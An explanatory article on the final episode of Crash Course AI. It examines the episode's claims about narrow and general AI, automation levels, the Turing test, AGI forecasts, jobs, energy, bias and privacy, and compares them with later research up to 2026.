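# Crash Course AI's final episode on the future of artificial intelligence

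## The series and its last episode

"The Future of Artificial Intelligence" is the twentieth and last episode of Crash Course AI, a series of short videos that introduces artificial intelligence (AI) to students and the general public. The educational YouTube channel Crash Course released it on 27 December 2019. Jabril Ashe hosts the episode, which runs 10 minutes 50 seconds. He asks which abilities AI systems lacked at the time, whether a single machine might one day do everything that people can, and what society could gain and lose from the systems already in use. He does not predict when such a machine might be built, and he sums up the future in one word as "complicated".

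### Makers and audience

John and Hank Green, brothers who had built a following with a video blog called Vlogbrothers, started Crash Course in January 2012 with courses in world history and biology. Their production company is Complexly. From 2015 they worked with PBS Digital Studios, the web-video arm of the American public broadcaster PBS, which helped fund the channel and find sponsors. The AI series came out of that partnership. By November 2019, a month before the last AI episode, Crash Course had 10 million subscribers.

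Complexly was a for-profit company when the series came out. In February 2026 the Greens turned it into a nonprofit. According to Tubefilter's *Hank and John Green are cultivating trust by turning their production company* (2026), they did so partly to reduce pressure from outside shareholders. Both brothers had to give up any equity they held, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by Newsday (2026). PBS is among the nonprofit's first supporters.

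The AI course began on 9 August 2019. Ashe, who also has his own YouTube channel, appears with John Green Bot, a robot named after John Green. The robot plays the pupil. Ashe loads a program into it, and viewers see what it can then do and where it fails. The early episodes explain how machines learn from data. Later ones cover language, robotics, games, recommendations and web search, and episode 18 covers algorithmic bias, meaning systematic unfairness in an AI system's outputs, often inherited from its training data. In five of the twenty episodes, judging by the titles in Crash Course's *Artificial Intelligence* and other episode lists, viewers build something themselves, such as a program that reads handwriting or one that recommends films.

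Computer scientists wrote the scripts, so the last episode's doubts about what machines could do came from people who worked on such machines. Plex's streaming listing, *Crash Course Artificial Intelligence*, credits two of them, Tim Weninger and Lana Yarosh. Yarosh confirms her role in *About Me*, the biography on her website, where she lists writing for the series among the things she is proudest of. She works at the University of Minnesota and studies how people interact with computers. The evidence for Weninger is weaker. His University of Notre Dame biography, *Timothy Weninger*, describes a computer scientist who researches social media and AI, which fits, but it doesn't mention Crash Course. A third writer, Yonatan Bisk, does not appear in Plex's credits. He is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, where he studies how machines might learn language through perception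 and interaction. In the last episode, Ashe's example of researchers joining separate branches of AI is teaching a robot to understand language, which is close to Bisk's field.

AI4K12, an American project on teaching AI in schools, gives the level of the series as "middle school and up" on its catalogue page, *Crash Course Artificial Intelligence*. In the United States, that means from about age eleven. Crash Course's *About* says the channel aims its courses somewhat higher, at high school and college classes. Complexly's *About Crash Course* reports that around 65% of viewers watch without being enrolled in a related class. That figure is for the whole channel, and the AI series may differ, but it suggests that many people saw the last episode without a teacher to add what the script left out.

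Crash Course had a civic purpose as well as a classroom one. It wrote in its preview of the series that AI could do "amazing things" but also had "great potential for peril", and that people who never write software therefore needed to understand it as much as those who do. The shorter blurbs that AI4K12 and Plex use mention the amazing things but not the peril.

### What the series means by AI

People use "AI" for anything from a chess program to a robot in a film, so Ashe defines it in the first episode, PBS's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). He says that a machine has artificial intelligence if it can interpret data, potentially learn from them, and use that knowledge to adapt and reach specific goals. A machine can meet this low standard without thinking like a person, and the word "potentially" leaves room for programs that follow hand-written rules and never learn. Ashe contrasts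 this definition with the machine of novels and films that can answer any question and do whatever a human does, a picture he considers rigid and not very realistic. By his definition, a robot vacuum cleaner and the software that picks advertisements on Instagram both count as AI.

Ashe then shows how little such a machine may be able to do. He describes loading John Green Bot with a program that learns from a set of photographs, some of Ashe and some not. Shown a new selfie, the robot says, "You are Jabril." Shown someone else, it can say only that this is not Jabril, because it has no other names to give. When Ashe wonders aloud why anyone would choose a bagel over a doughnut, the robot tells him that he is Jabril.

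The joke is close to the truth, because a program like this is a classifier. It takes an input, here the grid of numbers that makes up a digital photograph, and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. During training, people supply correctly labeled photographs, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its answers mostly match the labels. This one has two labels, so it can give only two answers, whatever people show it. More photographs would make it better at telling Ashe from other people, but it still could not answer a question about bagels.

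John Green Bot is in this respect an example of narrow AI, a system built for one task or a few, such as recognising a face or recommending a film. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a single system that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. The difference is range rather than skill, so a program that beats every human at chess is still narrow if it plays only chess. A machine of average ability would be general if it could do most mental work, from arithmetic to learning an unfamiliar card game. Ashe does not use the phrase "narrow AI" in the first or last episode. In the last, he refers to "specialized AIs" and introduces AGI as an "ultimate AI for all applications". That wording could suggest something beyond human ability, but the only measure he then describes compares a machine with an ordinary person.

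The AI programs of the 1950s could not even tell one face from another, and Ashe credits the progress since then to more computing power and more data. He compares the IBM 7090, a room-sized machine that did about 200,000 operations a second, with a modern supercomputer that does more than 30 quadrillion. The 7090 would have needed 4,753 years to do what the supercomputer does in one second. (Ashe says the 7090 was running in 1956, but IBM delivered the first one in 1959.) The data comes from people uploading photographs, clicking links and paying by card, which creates examples that programs can learn from.

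### AI in December 2019

By the end of 2019, AI systems could do many single jobs, some of them very well. They recognised people in photographs, completed text messages, recommended videos, helped banks decide on loans and screened job applications before a human read them. That autumn DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that its program AlphaStar had reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II. Conversation was much weaker. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could set an alarm but failed to interpret a plain question from Ashe in the first episode, where he remarks that being unable to do most of what humans do is "pretty standard for AI these days". Programs that wrote text were improving fast, though few people outside the field had used one. In episode 8, *Make an AI sound like a YouTuber (LAB)*, viewers trained a small recurrent neural network, a design that processes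 text one piece at a time, on transcripts of Vlogbrothers videos, so that it could complete a sentence in John Green's manner from a single word. The links below the video included a demonstration of GPT-2, a far larger language model from the company OpenAI, which could continue a prompt with fluent sentences but soon lost coherence. In December 2019, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, someone who judged AI by what a phone could do had good reason to find it unimpressive. Demonstrations like GPT-2's were better evidence that this might soon change.

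### The running order

The episode has seven parts, according to the transcript in PBS Wisconsin's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence #20* (2019). Ashe opens with three themes from the series: AI is in more places than ever, it is "awesome", and it "doesn't work that well yet". He then discusses milestones that AI had not reached, using the engineers' scale for self-driving cars as a model, and invites viewers to invent similar scales for other systems. He introduces general AI through Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell it from a person. The next two parts cover AI's benefits, from cheaper healthcare to a garden that waters itself, and its drawbacks, chiefly lost jobs. The sixth part covers privacy and focuses on shopping records, cameras and phone location data. Ashe closes by urging viewers to stay educated and involved, and gives them questions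 to ask whenever a company or government introduces a new AI system.

A hand count of the transcript gives about 1,850 words, divided roughly as follows.

| Part of the episode | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and three themes | 200 | 11% |
| Milestones | 320 | 17% |
| General AI | 425 | 23% |
| Benefits | 225 | 12% |
| Costs | 180 | 10% |
| Privacy | 180 | 10% |
| Closing | 315 | 17% |

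General AI takes up the largest share of the episode, but more than half of that part is history. After discussing Turing, Ashe spends only about 110 words, some 6% of the episode, on whether AGI is possible, what researchers were doing towards it and how far away it seemed. That is little for a subject the channel put at the front of its publicity. In its own summary, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the channel says it spent much of the series explaining why the AGI of films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina* did not exist.

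The episode spends more time on harms than on benefits. Costs and privacy take up about a fifth of the script, compared with an eighth for the good that AI might do, and the closing part gives more warnings about weak legal protection. Jobs take up about half of the costs part. Energy use gets two sentences, and bias gets one, presumably because Ashe had already covered bias in a full episode two instalments earlier.

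Much of the closing part is about what viewers can do themselves. Ashe reminds them that in the labs they used some of the same techniques as the largest companies, and says he is excited to see what future they decide to build. Most of the six free resources that Crash Course listed under the video are also practical, including programming tutorials and beginners' machine learning competitions. Ashe then brings back John Green Bot, which has learned another label but is still a narrow system. When he asks it to identify an object, it answers "Pizza!", and he is pleased that it has got beyond doughnuts and bagels.

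## Narrow AI, general AI and how far off it seemed

Ashe begins with things AI could not yet do. Robot footballers were not ready to play human professionals, and Siri had trouble understanding him. He suggests that people can list the abilities any AI system would need to advance, then use the list to judge how far research has come and how far it has to go. This lets him discuss progress without predicting dates. But the method only works if the milestones are right, and his worked example, the self-driving car, contains some mistakes.

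### The driving levels

The Society of Automotive Engineers, now SAE International, first issued its levels of driving automation in January 2014. There are six levels, not five as Ashe says, because the scale starts at level 0, where the human does all the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), the edition in force when the episode came out, sorts the levels by whether the human or the system steers, controls speed, watches the road and takes over when something fails.

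At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and the driver does the rest. Ashe's example is cruise control that keeps the car at a constant speed. This is a small mistake, but it obscures what the engineers mean by automation. In a note, they place ordinary cruise control at level 0 because it does not respond to anything outside the car. It will drive into a traffic jam at full speed unless the driver brakes. Adaptive cruise control does count as level 1, because it slows the car to keep a gap behind the one in front.

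Ashe describes level 3 more accurately, as a car that drives itself with a human taking over if something goes wrong. The person does not have to watch the road but must respond when the car signals for help, and the car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. Ashe leaves out that a level 3 system works only in conditions set by its manufacturer, such as traffic jams on freeways.

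Ashe skips levels 2 and 4, and leaving out level 4 matters more now than it did in 2019. A level 4 car drives itself within a set area or set conditions, and if it fails it can bring itself to a safe stop without human help. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on the SAE levels for the general public, gives a local driverless taxi as its example of level 4 and describes level 5 as the same thing everywhere and in all conditions. Ashe illustrates level 5 with a passenger who drinks a smoothie and watches Crash Course on the way to work. He was right that no car could do "all this" in 2019, and there is still no level 5 car in late 2026. But a level 4 taxi offers the same ride if the whole journey lies inside its area, and Waymo, Google's sister company, now sells such rides in several American cities.

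The levels describe how people and machines divide the work, not how well a car drives. They apply to single features, so one car can have level 1 cruise control and a level 3 system for traffic jams. Both points complicate Ashe's next step, applying the idea to other kinds of AI.

### A scale for assistants

Ashe proposes that an AI assistant might be at level 1 if it sets alarms but people still need to check its work. He then asks what levels 2 to 5 would be, and what it would take for AI to be as good as a human assistant.

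Four years later, researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar scale for AI in general. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) follows the model of the driving levels but separates how well a system performs from how much it does without a person, which Ashe had combined. It rates performance by comparing AI with people, and it rates narrow and general systems separately.

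| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator | People doing small tasks online |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None |
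| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, a chess computer | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

Morris and colleagues put Siri at level 2, one step above where Ashe put the assistants of 2019. They call their ratings approximate, but the main reason for the difference is that they rate Siri only on the few tasks it was built for, while Ashe was thinking about how much he still had to do himself.

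Their second scale, for autonomy, deals with that. It also has six levels, from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent that acts alone. A grammar checker is a tool, while a language model that summarises documents on request is a consultant. Their example of an agent was an autonomous personal assistant, which they marked as not yet available. That comes close to answering Ashe's question about level 5. Companies now offer agents that do long computer tasks on their own, but users still have to check the results, so part of his complaint about level 1 also applies to these far more capable systems.

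Morris and colleagues add that people may sensibly choose less autonomy than the technology allows. For example, even if level 5 cars become common, a driving examiner will still need a car that the candidate has to drive.

Their scheme's weakness is that it came without a test. To reach a given level, a general system must perform well enough on "most" cognitive tasks, but they didn't specify which tasks or what share of them, so two laboratories could put the same system at different levels. Several of the same researchers returned to the problem in March 2026 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides thinking into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. It proposes giving AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same unpublished tasks, then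 calculating the percentage of people each system beats in each faculty.

A profile like this is more informative than a single level, because a system could beat nearly everyone at reasoning and still be worse than most people at learning something new. So far the profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests, particularly for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Specialists were still working out how to measure milestones more than six years after Ashe asked viewers for them.

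### Turing's game

Ashe goes back to Alan Turing to explain why anyone would want general AI. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" depended too much on what people mean by the words, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator sends them typed questions to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Ashe starts with a human and a machine instead, as most people now do when they describe the test.

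He reads out four of Turing's sample questions but not the answers. The first is a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland. The reply is "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." The second is to add 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. The last two are about chess. The respondent claims to know the game, then solves a simple problem by giving checkmate with a rook.

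Turing does not explain the mistake, but he remarks that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Fast, accurate arithmetic would expose a machine pretending to be a man, so the pause and the wrong digit are probably part of the disguise.

Ashe concludes that the game "suggests a unified goal for AI", namely AGI. Turing gives this some support, since he liked the question-and-answer format because it could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and an interrogator would soon catch a machine that could only play chess. But Turing was asking whether some imaginable computer could do well in the game, not setting a goal for a research field that barely existed. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, finds no textual evidence that Turing meant the game even as a definition of intelligence; Turing claimed only to offer a criterion for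 thinking. Turing also accepted that a machine might think in a very unhuman way and therefore lose. And a player can refuse to write a sonnet, get a sum wrong and still win, which makes the game an odd standard for general ability.

In 2025 AI systems passed. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 online workers. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was human. Across 1,023 games the researchers got these results:

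| System | Share of games in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), playing a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 (Meta), playing a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), no persona | 21% |

A score of 50% would mean that interrogators could not tell the machine from the human. GPT-4.5 with a persona scored significantly higher, so people found it more convincing than the actual humans. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not simply guessing.

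The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who typed short replies with some slang and didn't know much about the world. The researchers also delayed the models' messages to imitate reading, thinking and typing. As in Turing's sum, the machine does better by appearing to know less. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game is fundamentally a test of humanlikeness and gives at most indirect evidence of intelligence. Morris and colleagues had already rejected it as a measure of AGI, partly because people are easy to fool. A five-minute chat also gives an interrogator little time to explore the range of subjects that made the game look like a test of general ability.

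### "Nowhere near"

Ashe says little about when AGI might arrive. He says that nobody is sure it is possible and that researchers are taking "baby steps" to combine specialised subfields. He describes most of AI as still science fiction and says "we're nowhere near Blade Runner, Her, or any similar movies". He also reminds viewers, before they get excited about combining everything into an AGI, that researchers "still don't know how to make specialized AIs for most problems". He gives no year and cites no forecast of AGI. The 20-year research roadmap he mentions concerns the benefits of AI more broadly.

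The remark about specialised AI was true in 2019, but it was a poor guide to what came next. It assumed researchers would have to solve problems one by one and then combine the solutions. Instead, companies trained single language models on enormous amounts of text and got systems that could do many things passably before they could do most of them well. This is why Morris and colleagues could class the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only "emerging". It wrote decent short essays and simple code but was weak at mathematics and facts. GPT-2, which Crash Course had linked to, was an early model of this kind.

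The two films have also aged differently. The artificial people in *Blade Runner* have bodies that pass for human, and nobody is close to building one. In *Her*, a lonely man talks to his operating system and falls in love with it. Whether software could ever return his feelings is an open question, but ordinary consumer products can now hold a fluent spoken conversation.

### A failed forecast from 1970

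Of the first and last episodes, only the first includes a dated forecast of human-level AI. In PBS's transcript, Ashe quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as claiming in 1970 that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human within "three to eight years". Ashe lists this among "ridiculously wrong predictions" and adds that "we're not even close to that now".

The quotation comes from Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The machine Minsky predicted would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke, then teach itself to genius level within months. Darrach checked the forecast with other AI researchers. Many thought the timetable "somewhat wishful", and a common reply was "give us 15 years", but all agreed that such a machine would come. If Darrach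 reported them accurately, other researchers were also far too optimistic.

There is some reason to be careful with the quotation. Darrach gives Turing's first name as Ronald, and writes that he got gooseflesh when he realised the robot was thinking the same thing he was. Minsky also liked to provoke. The science writer John Horgan, who interviewed him in 1993, recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (2026) that a former associate of Minsky's advised asking him whether he meant a remark, and not using it unless he said it three times. Others interested in AI at the time were more cautious. In 1972 the researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London, and most of them expected something like human-level AI to take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

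Minsky's failed prediction is a good reason to distrust any one expert who confidently promises AGI within a few years, but it gives very little information about how far away AGI was in 2019. Ashe's explanation weakens the comparison further. He says the pioneers underestimated how much data and computing power AI would need, and both had grown enormously since. If the early forecasts failed because data and computing power were scarce, the argument for dismissing later forecasts was weaker in 2019 than in 1978.

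### The surveys Ashe could have used

By 2019 there was better evidence of expert opinion than one quotation. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017, published in a journal in 2018), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers who published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years of 2016 (by 2061) and a 10% chance within nine years (by 2025).

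Respondents disagreed widely around those averages. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave even odds within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. Wording made an even larger difference. When Grace and colleagues asked some of the respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the answer rose from 45 years to 122. The two questions are logically very similar, so the respondents did not have a precise date in mind.

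Still, other surveys produced estimates within the same few decades. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013 with a less demanding definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) draws mostly on answers collected in September and October 2019, just before the last episode came out, but it was published too late for the episode's writers to use.

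| Survey | Asked in | Respondents | Even odds of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | Around 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019, a few in 2020 | 296 machine learning researchers | 2060 |

"Nowhere near" fairly describes a date 40 years away. But a viewer who was twelve in 2019 will be about 53 in 2060, and in 2016 the researchers had also given a one in ten chance of human-level AI by 2025. Ashe could have mentioned both in a sentence and warned how uncertain the numbers were.

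The surveys also asked about smaller milestones, some of which researchers misjudged. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, but language models did so earlier. They expected AI to do routine, independent research in mathematics by about 2059. AI has not fully met their description, which includes choosing which theorems to prove, but by late 2026 it had settled famous open problems. Physical work progressed more slowly than expected. The median forecast for a robot that folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant was 2022, but no robot could do this by the end of that year. Some researchers were already revising their views when Ashe recorded the episode. Zhang and colleagues found that the expected date for an AI-written bestseller had moved from 2059 to 2034 in three years, and suggest progress in language models as a possible reason.

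In 2026, experts still disagree about AGI, partly because they have no common way to measure it. Burnell and colleagues, who give no date for AGI, write that without a clear framework people often underestimate or overhype existing AI, which makes it hard to know how much further there is to go.

### Ashe's own milestones in late 2026

Voice assistants have changed the most of Ashe's examples. He complained that Siri did not understand what he was saying. Assistants built on language models now follow ordinary speech, remember what the user said earlier in a conversation and answer questions on almost any subject. They also make mistakes in fluent, confident sentences, which can be harder to notice than an older assistant's mistakes, such as setting an alarm for the wrong time.

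Driverless cars have made partial progress and work as taxis in some places. Robot footballers have made the least progress. They have to see, run, keep their balance and cooperate at speed, and they are still no match for human professionals. In the 1990s RoboCup, the main international competition for them, set a goal of having robots beat the human World Cup champions by the middle of the twenty-first century.

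## The benefits and harms the episode describes

Ashe's hopes and worries for the coming decades do not depend on general AI. He thinks specialised systems could do a great deal of good, and takes his examples from a research plan by the computer scientists Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman. According to Ashe, they predict that AI will reduce healthcare costs, personalise education, speed up scientific discovery and help national defence.

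### The research roadmap

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) draws on the views of 91 researchers from universities and companies, gathered at three workshops. Gil and Selman wanted the American government to fund AI research on a much larger scale. They describe what AI could do if the money arrives and the research succeeds, so "predict" is a little strong.

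The episode's evidence for cheaper healthcare is thin. It cites programs that diagnose some skin cancers more accurately than a dermatologist, and software that could make 30% of breast biopsies unnecessary. But its only figure for overall savings, a cut of up to 50% in treatment costs, comes from a 2016 press release by Frost & Sullivan, a market research company. In education, it points to software that already adjusts reading and maths exercises to each pupil. In science, AI was at the time picking out patterns in more telescope and collider data than people could look through. It has since settled open problems in mathematics.

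Attackers can use AI tools too, although Ashe lists defence only as a benefit. In a 2016 experiment, AI-based phishing on Twitter got a response from 34% of its targets, compared with 38% for a human attacker, and it targeted almost eight times as many people in the same time.

Gil and Selman recommend national research centres, each with about 100 academics, 200 engineers and 500 students. They also want laboratories inside working institutions, such as hospitals where researchers could test AI with consenting patients. Each laboratory would spend around $100 million a year on AI research for several decades. The government adopted a smaller version of the idea in 2020, when the National Science Foundation began to fund AI research institutes at about $20 million each over five years.

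Ashe says the roadmap is optimistic because more people than ever are learning to build AI systems and there is plenty of digital data to train those systems. Gil and Selman credit large datasets and large teams of engineers with the recent progress, and they report that students were flocking to AI courses. But they also describe shortages of both experts and data. They expected demand for AI experts to outgrow supply for decades, partly because companies were hiring away the professors who would train them. They write that many areas of AI were "starving for appropriate data". Most public datasets consisted of labeled examples for classifiers like John Green Bot's, and hospital records were hard to obtain. Ashe's examples of data are newspapers and tweets, which anyone could download in 2019 but which would not help much with a rare disease.

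He also leaves out what they wrote about general AI. They expected AI systems to be "far from having general intelligent capabilities" even after 20 years, around 2039. Citing this would have given the claim "nowhere near" a source and a date. Their prediction was also more confident than the combined forecast of the researchers surveyed in 2016.

### China's 100 billion dollars

To show how seriously governments take AI, Ashe says that China's plan calls for more than $100 billion in funding over ten years. The episode's page gives no source for the figure, but it probably comes from the development plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017. That plan, which Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated in *Full Translation*, has a figure of similar size, a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the scale of China's core AI industry by 2030. *Plan to put China in AI industry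 vanguard* (Ma, 2017) converts this to $147.9 billion.

However, the target is for the size of the industry, not for government spending on it. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, published the month the episode came out, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated that public spending on AI research and development in 2018 was $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion for civilian research and no more than about $2.7 billion for military research. Even the upper ends of both estimates would total only $84 billion over ten years, although spending could grow.

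China has since spent heavily on the chips that AI needs. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, the state chip fund received $29 billion in 2019 and another $47.5 billion in 2024. Ashe's figure would be less wrong as a forecast of China's combined spending on AI and chips, but he presents it as the amount the plan calls for.

### Drivers and factory workers

Ashe worries most about jobs. He says driving is among the most common jobs in the United States, and self-driving vehicles might replace drivers. He cites manufacturing as a precedent, since its output has kept rising while jobs have disappeared.

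The claim about drivers probably comes from a map of the most common job in each state, made for American public radio. Overdrive's *Where driving jobs have arisen since 1978* reports that truck driver was the most common job in 29 states in 2014, down from 40 in 2000. But the result depends on how the government groups jobs. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Map* (2015) notes that the category combines all truck drivers and delivery people, while primary and secondary school teachers count separately. The mapmakers also excluded two vague categories of managers and salespeople. Even the most common job in a state can employ a small part of its workforce. Davey's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2017) puts the share of drivers at just over 4% in Wyoming and Idaho and up to 9% in parts of New York City. Nationally, about 15 million jobs involved operating a vehicle, so many jobs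 were at stake even if the map exaggerates the number.

Ashe says we can't know whether all 15 million people will lose their jobs. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, but most of these people don't drive taxis, and many load, deliver or repair things as well as drive.

For manufacturing, he relies on Moshe Vardi, whom he introduces as a Gödel Prize winner. The prize is for theoretical computer science, so it is weak evidence of Vardi's authority on employment. In *Will robots take our jobs?* (Vardi, 2016), Vardi writes that American manufacturing output had reached a record while factories employed fewer people than in the late 1940s. He admits that economists agree on the data more easily than on the causes, which could include globalisation and weaker unions. In *Humans, machines, and the future of work* (Vardi, 2016), he argues that the jobs had not all gone to countries like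 China, because China was losing factory jobs too.

In *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, the economist Susan Houseman (2018) disputes the output figures themselves. Government statisticians adjust for quality, so if this year's computer costs the same as last year's but is much faster, they record an increase in output even if the factory ships the same number of machines. Computers and electronics make up only about 13% of manufacturing, but they improved so quickly that they account for most of its apparent strength. From 1979 to 2000, manufacturing output grew at 97% of the rate for the whole private sector. Without computers, it grew at 45% of that rate. Most American factories were therefore producing only a little more, rather than much more with fewer people.

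Factory employment fell by 3.4 million, or 20%, between 2000 and 2007, while imports surged. According to the studies Houseman reviews, trade contributed significantly to this drop, and there is little evidence that automation caused it. She also cites an analysis showing that factory employment in China grew significantly between 1998 and 2014, which contradicts Vardi.

Robert Lawrence, a trade economist at Harvard, thinks productivity matters more than trade. When factories need fewer workers for each product, prices fall. Jobs could survive if people then bought many more goods, but in practice they spend much of the savings on services. In *Recent Manufacturing Employment Growth* (Lawrence, 2017), he points out that manufacturing's share of American jobs began to shrink in the 1950s, long before imports from China mattered. Those imports cost an estimated 985,000 factory jobs between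 1999 and 2011, less than a fifth of the total loss. The share also shrank in Germany and Japan, although both exported far more manufactured goods than they imported.

Lawrence and Houseman are partly explaining different things. Lawrence explains the slow decline that rich countries share well, while Houseman better explains why American losses were so steep after 2000. Neither supports Ashe's argument very well. Lawrence found that factories had added 1.6 million jobs between 2010 and 2016 while output per worker fell slightly, and concluded that fears of robots displacing large numbers of factory workers "appear misplaced" so far. The history of manufacturing shows that technology can shrink an industry's workforce over decades, but it was weak evidence in 2019 that AI was about to do so.

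### Employment in 2025 and 2026

Lawrence has since become more pessimistic about factory work. In the interview *Can Manufacturing Still Provide Inclusive Growth?* (Lawrence, 2025), he ranks technology first among the causes of the long decline, changing demand second and trade third. He expects more capable robots to spread, and says American factory employment was no higher than before COVID-19. It then fell by 72,000 between April and the end of 2025, according to RSM's *Manufacturing job losses continue*.

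This looks like Ashe's pattern, since output was not declining, according to a White House official who spoke to the Washington Examiner for *Trump's tariffs aren't raising prices, but they are shrinking America's manufacturing workforce*. But average tariffs rose from about 2% to 14% over the same months, and their effect is hard to separate from that of technology. Tom Barkin, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, blamed weak hiring across the economy partly on uncertainty and largely on productivity, but he did not say how much of that productivity came from AI.

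Ashe does not mention office work, where the evidence is more direct. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford University economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. In autumn 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no clear disruption across the whole American workforce since ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be right, because young programmers and call-centre workers are a small part of the workforce. If the Stanford economists are right that AI caused the decline, AI affected people starting office careers before it affected many truck drivers.

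### Energy and bias

Ashe says that computers use energy and that many machines running AI "can have a substantial carbon footprint". He gives no numbers, and he was probably wise to leave out one widely reported estimate. In June 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated that one unusually computationally intensive search for a better language-model design would emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes. Two years later David Patterson and colleagues, who had access to Google's records, calculated that the real search had emitted about 88 times less.

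His point about "massive amounts of machines" has held up better than the estimate for a single model. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and projects that their consumption will roughly double by 2030, mainly because of AI. These figures also include a lot of computing unrelated to AI.

Ashe also warns that AI systems "often end up with all kinds of biases you may not want". Gil and Selman say this matters in criminal justice, credit, hiring, college admissions and predictive policing, in which software suggests where crime will happen or who will commit it. They criticize companies for putting AI products on the market before working out how to make them safe and fair, and want researchers to identify uses that would do more harm than good.

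Predictive policing shows how bias can get into a system without anyone intending it. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police patrol one twice as often and so make more arrests there. A program trained on arrest records will rate that neighbourhood as more dangerous and send more patrols, which will lead to still more arrests, so training it on more of these records would not correct the mistake.

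### Target and the pregnant teenager

Ashe begins his discussion of privacy with what he calls a "now-famous story". The retailer Target worked out from a high-school student's shopping that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for maternity products, which her family saw before she had told anyone.

The story comes from Charles Duhigg's *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, a 2012 article in the New York Times Magazine. Duhigg describes how Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, studied women who had given their due dates when they joined the store's baby registry. Pole compared what they bought at each stage of pregnancy, such as unscented lotion and mineral supplements, and picked out about 25 products that he could use to score how likely a shopper was to be pregnant and estimate her due date. About a year later, a man went to a Target near Minneapolis and complained that the company was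 sending his daughter coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager called a few days later to apologise again, the father said he had learned that she was pregnant.

Pole's method is plausible, but the anecdote doesn't prove that it worked. Duhigg heard it from an employee who took part in the conversation, and he names neither the father nor the daughter. Target told him that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information, but would not discuss them all publicly. Duhigg also doesn't establish that Pole's score led Target to send the girl the coupons. In *Big data: are we making a big mistake?* (2014), the economist Tim Harford points out that nobody hears about the women who received baby coupons and were not pregnant. If Target sent enough coupons, some would have reached pregnant teenagers by chance.

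Ashe asks whether we want companies to use our data like this. His question applies whether the company guesses right or wrong, because a correct guess that someone is pregnant can reveal a secret, and a wrong one can still start a family argument.

### Leaving home late

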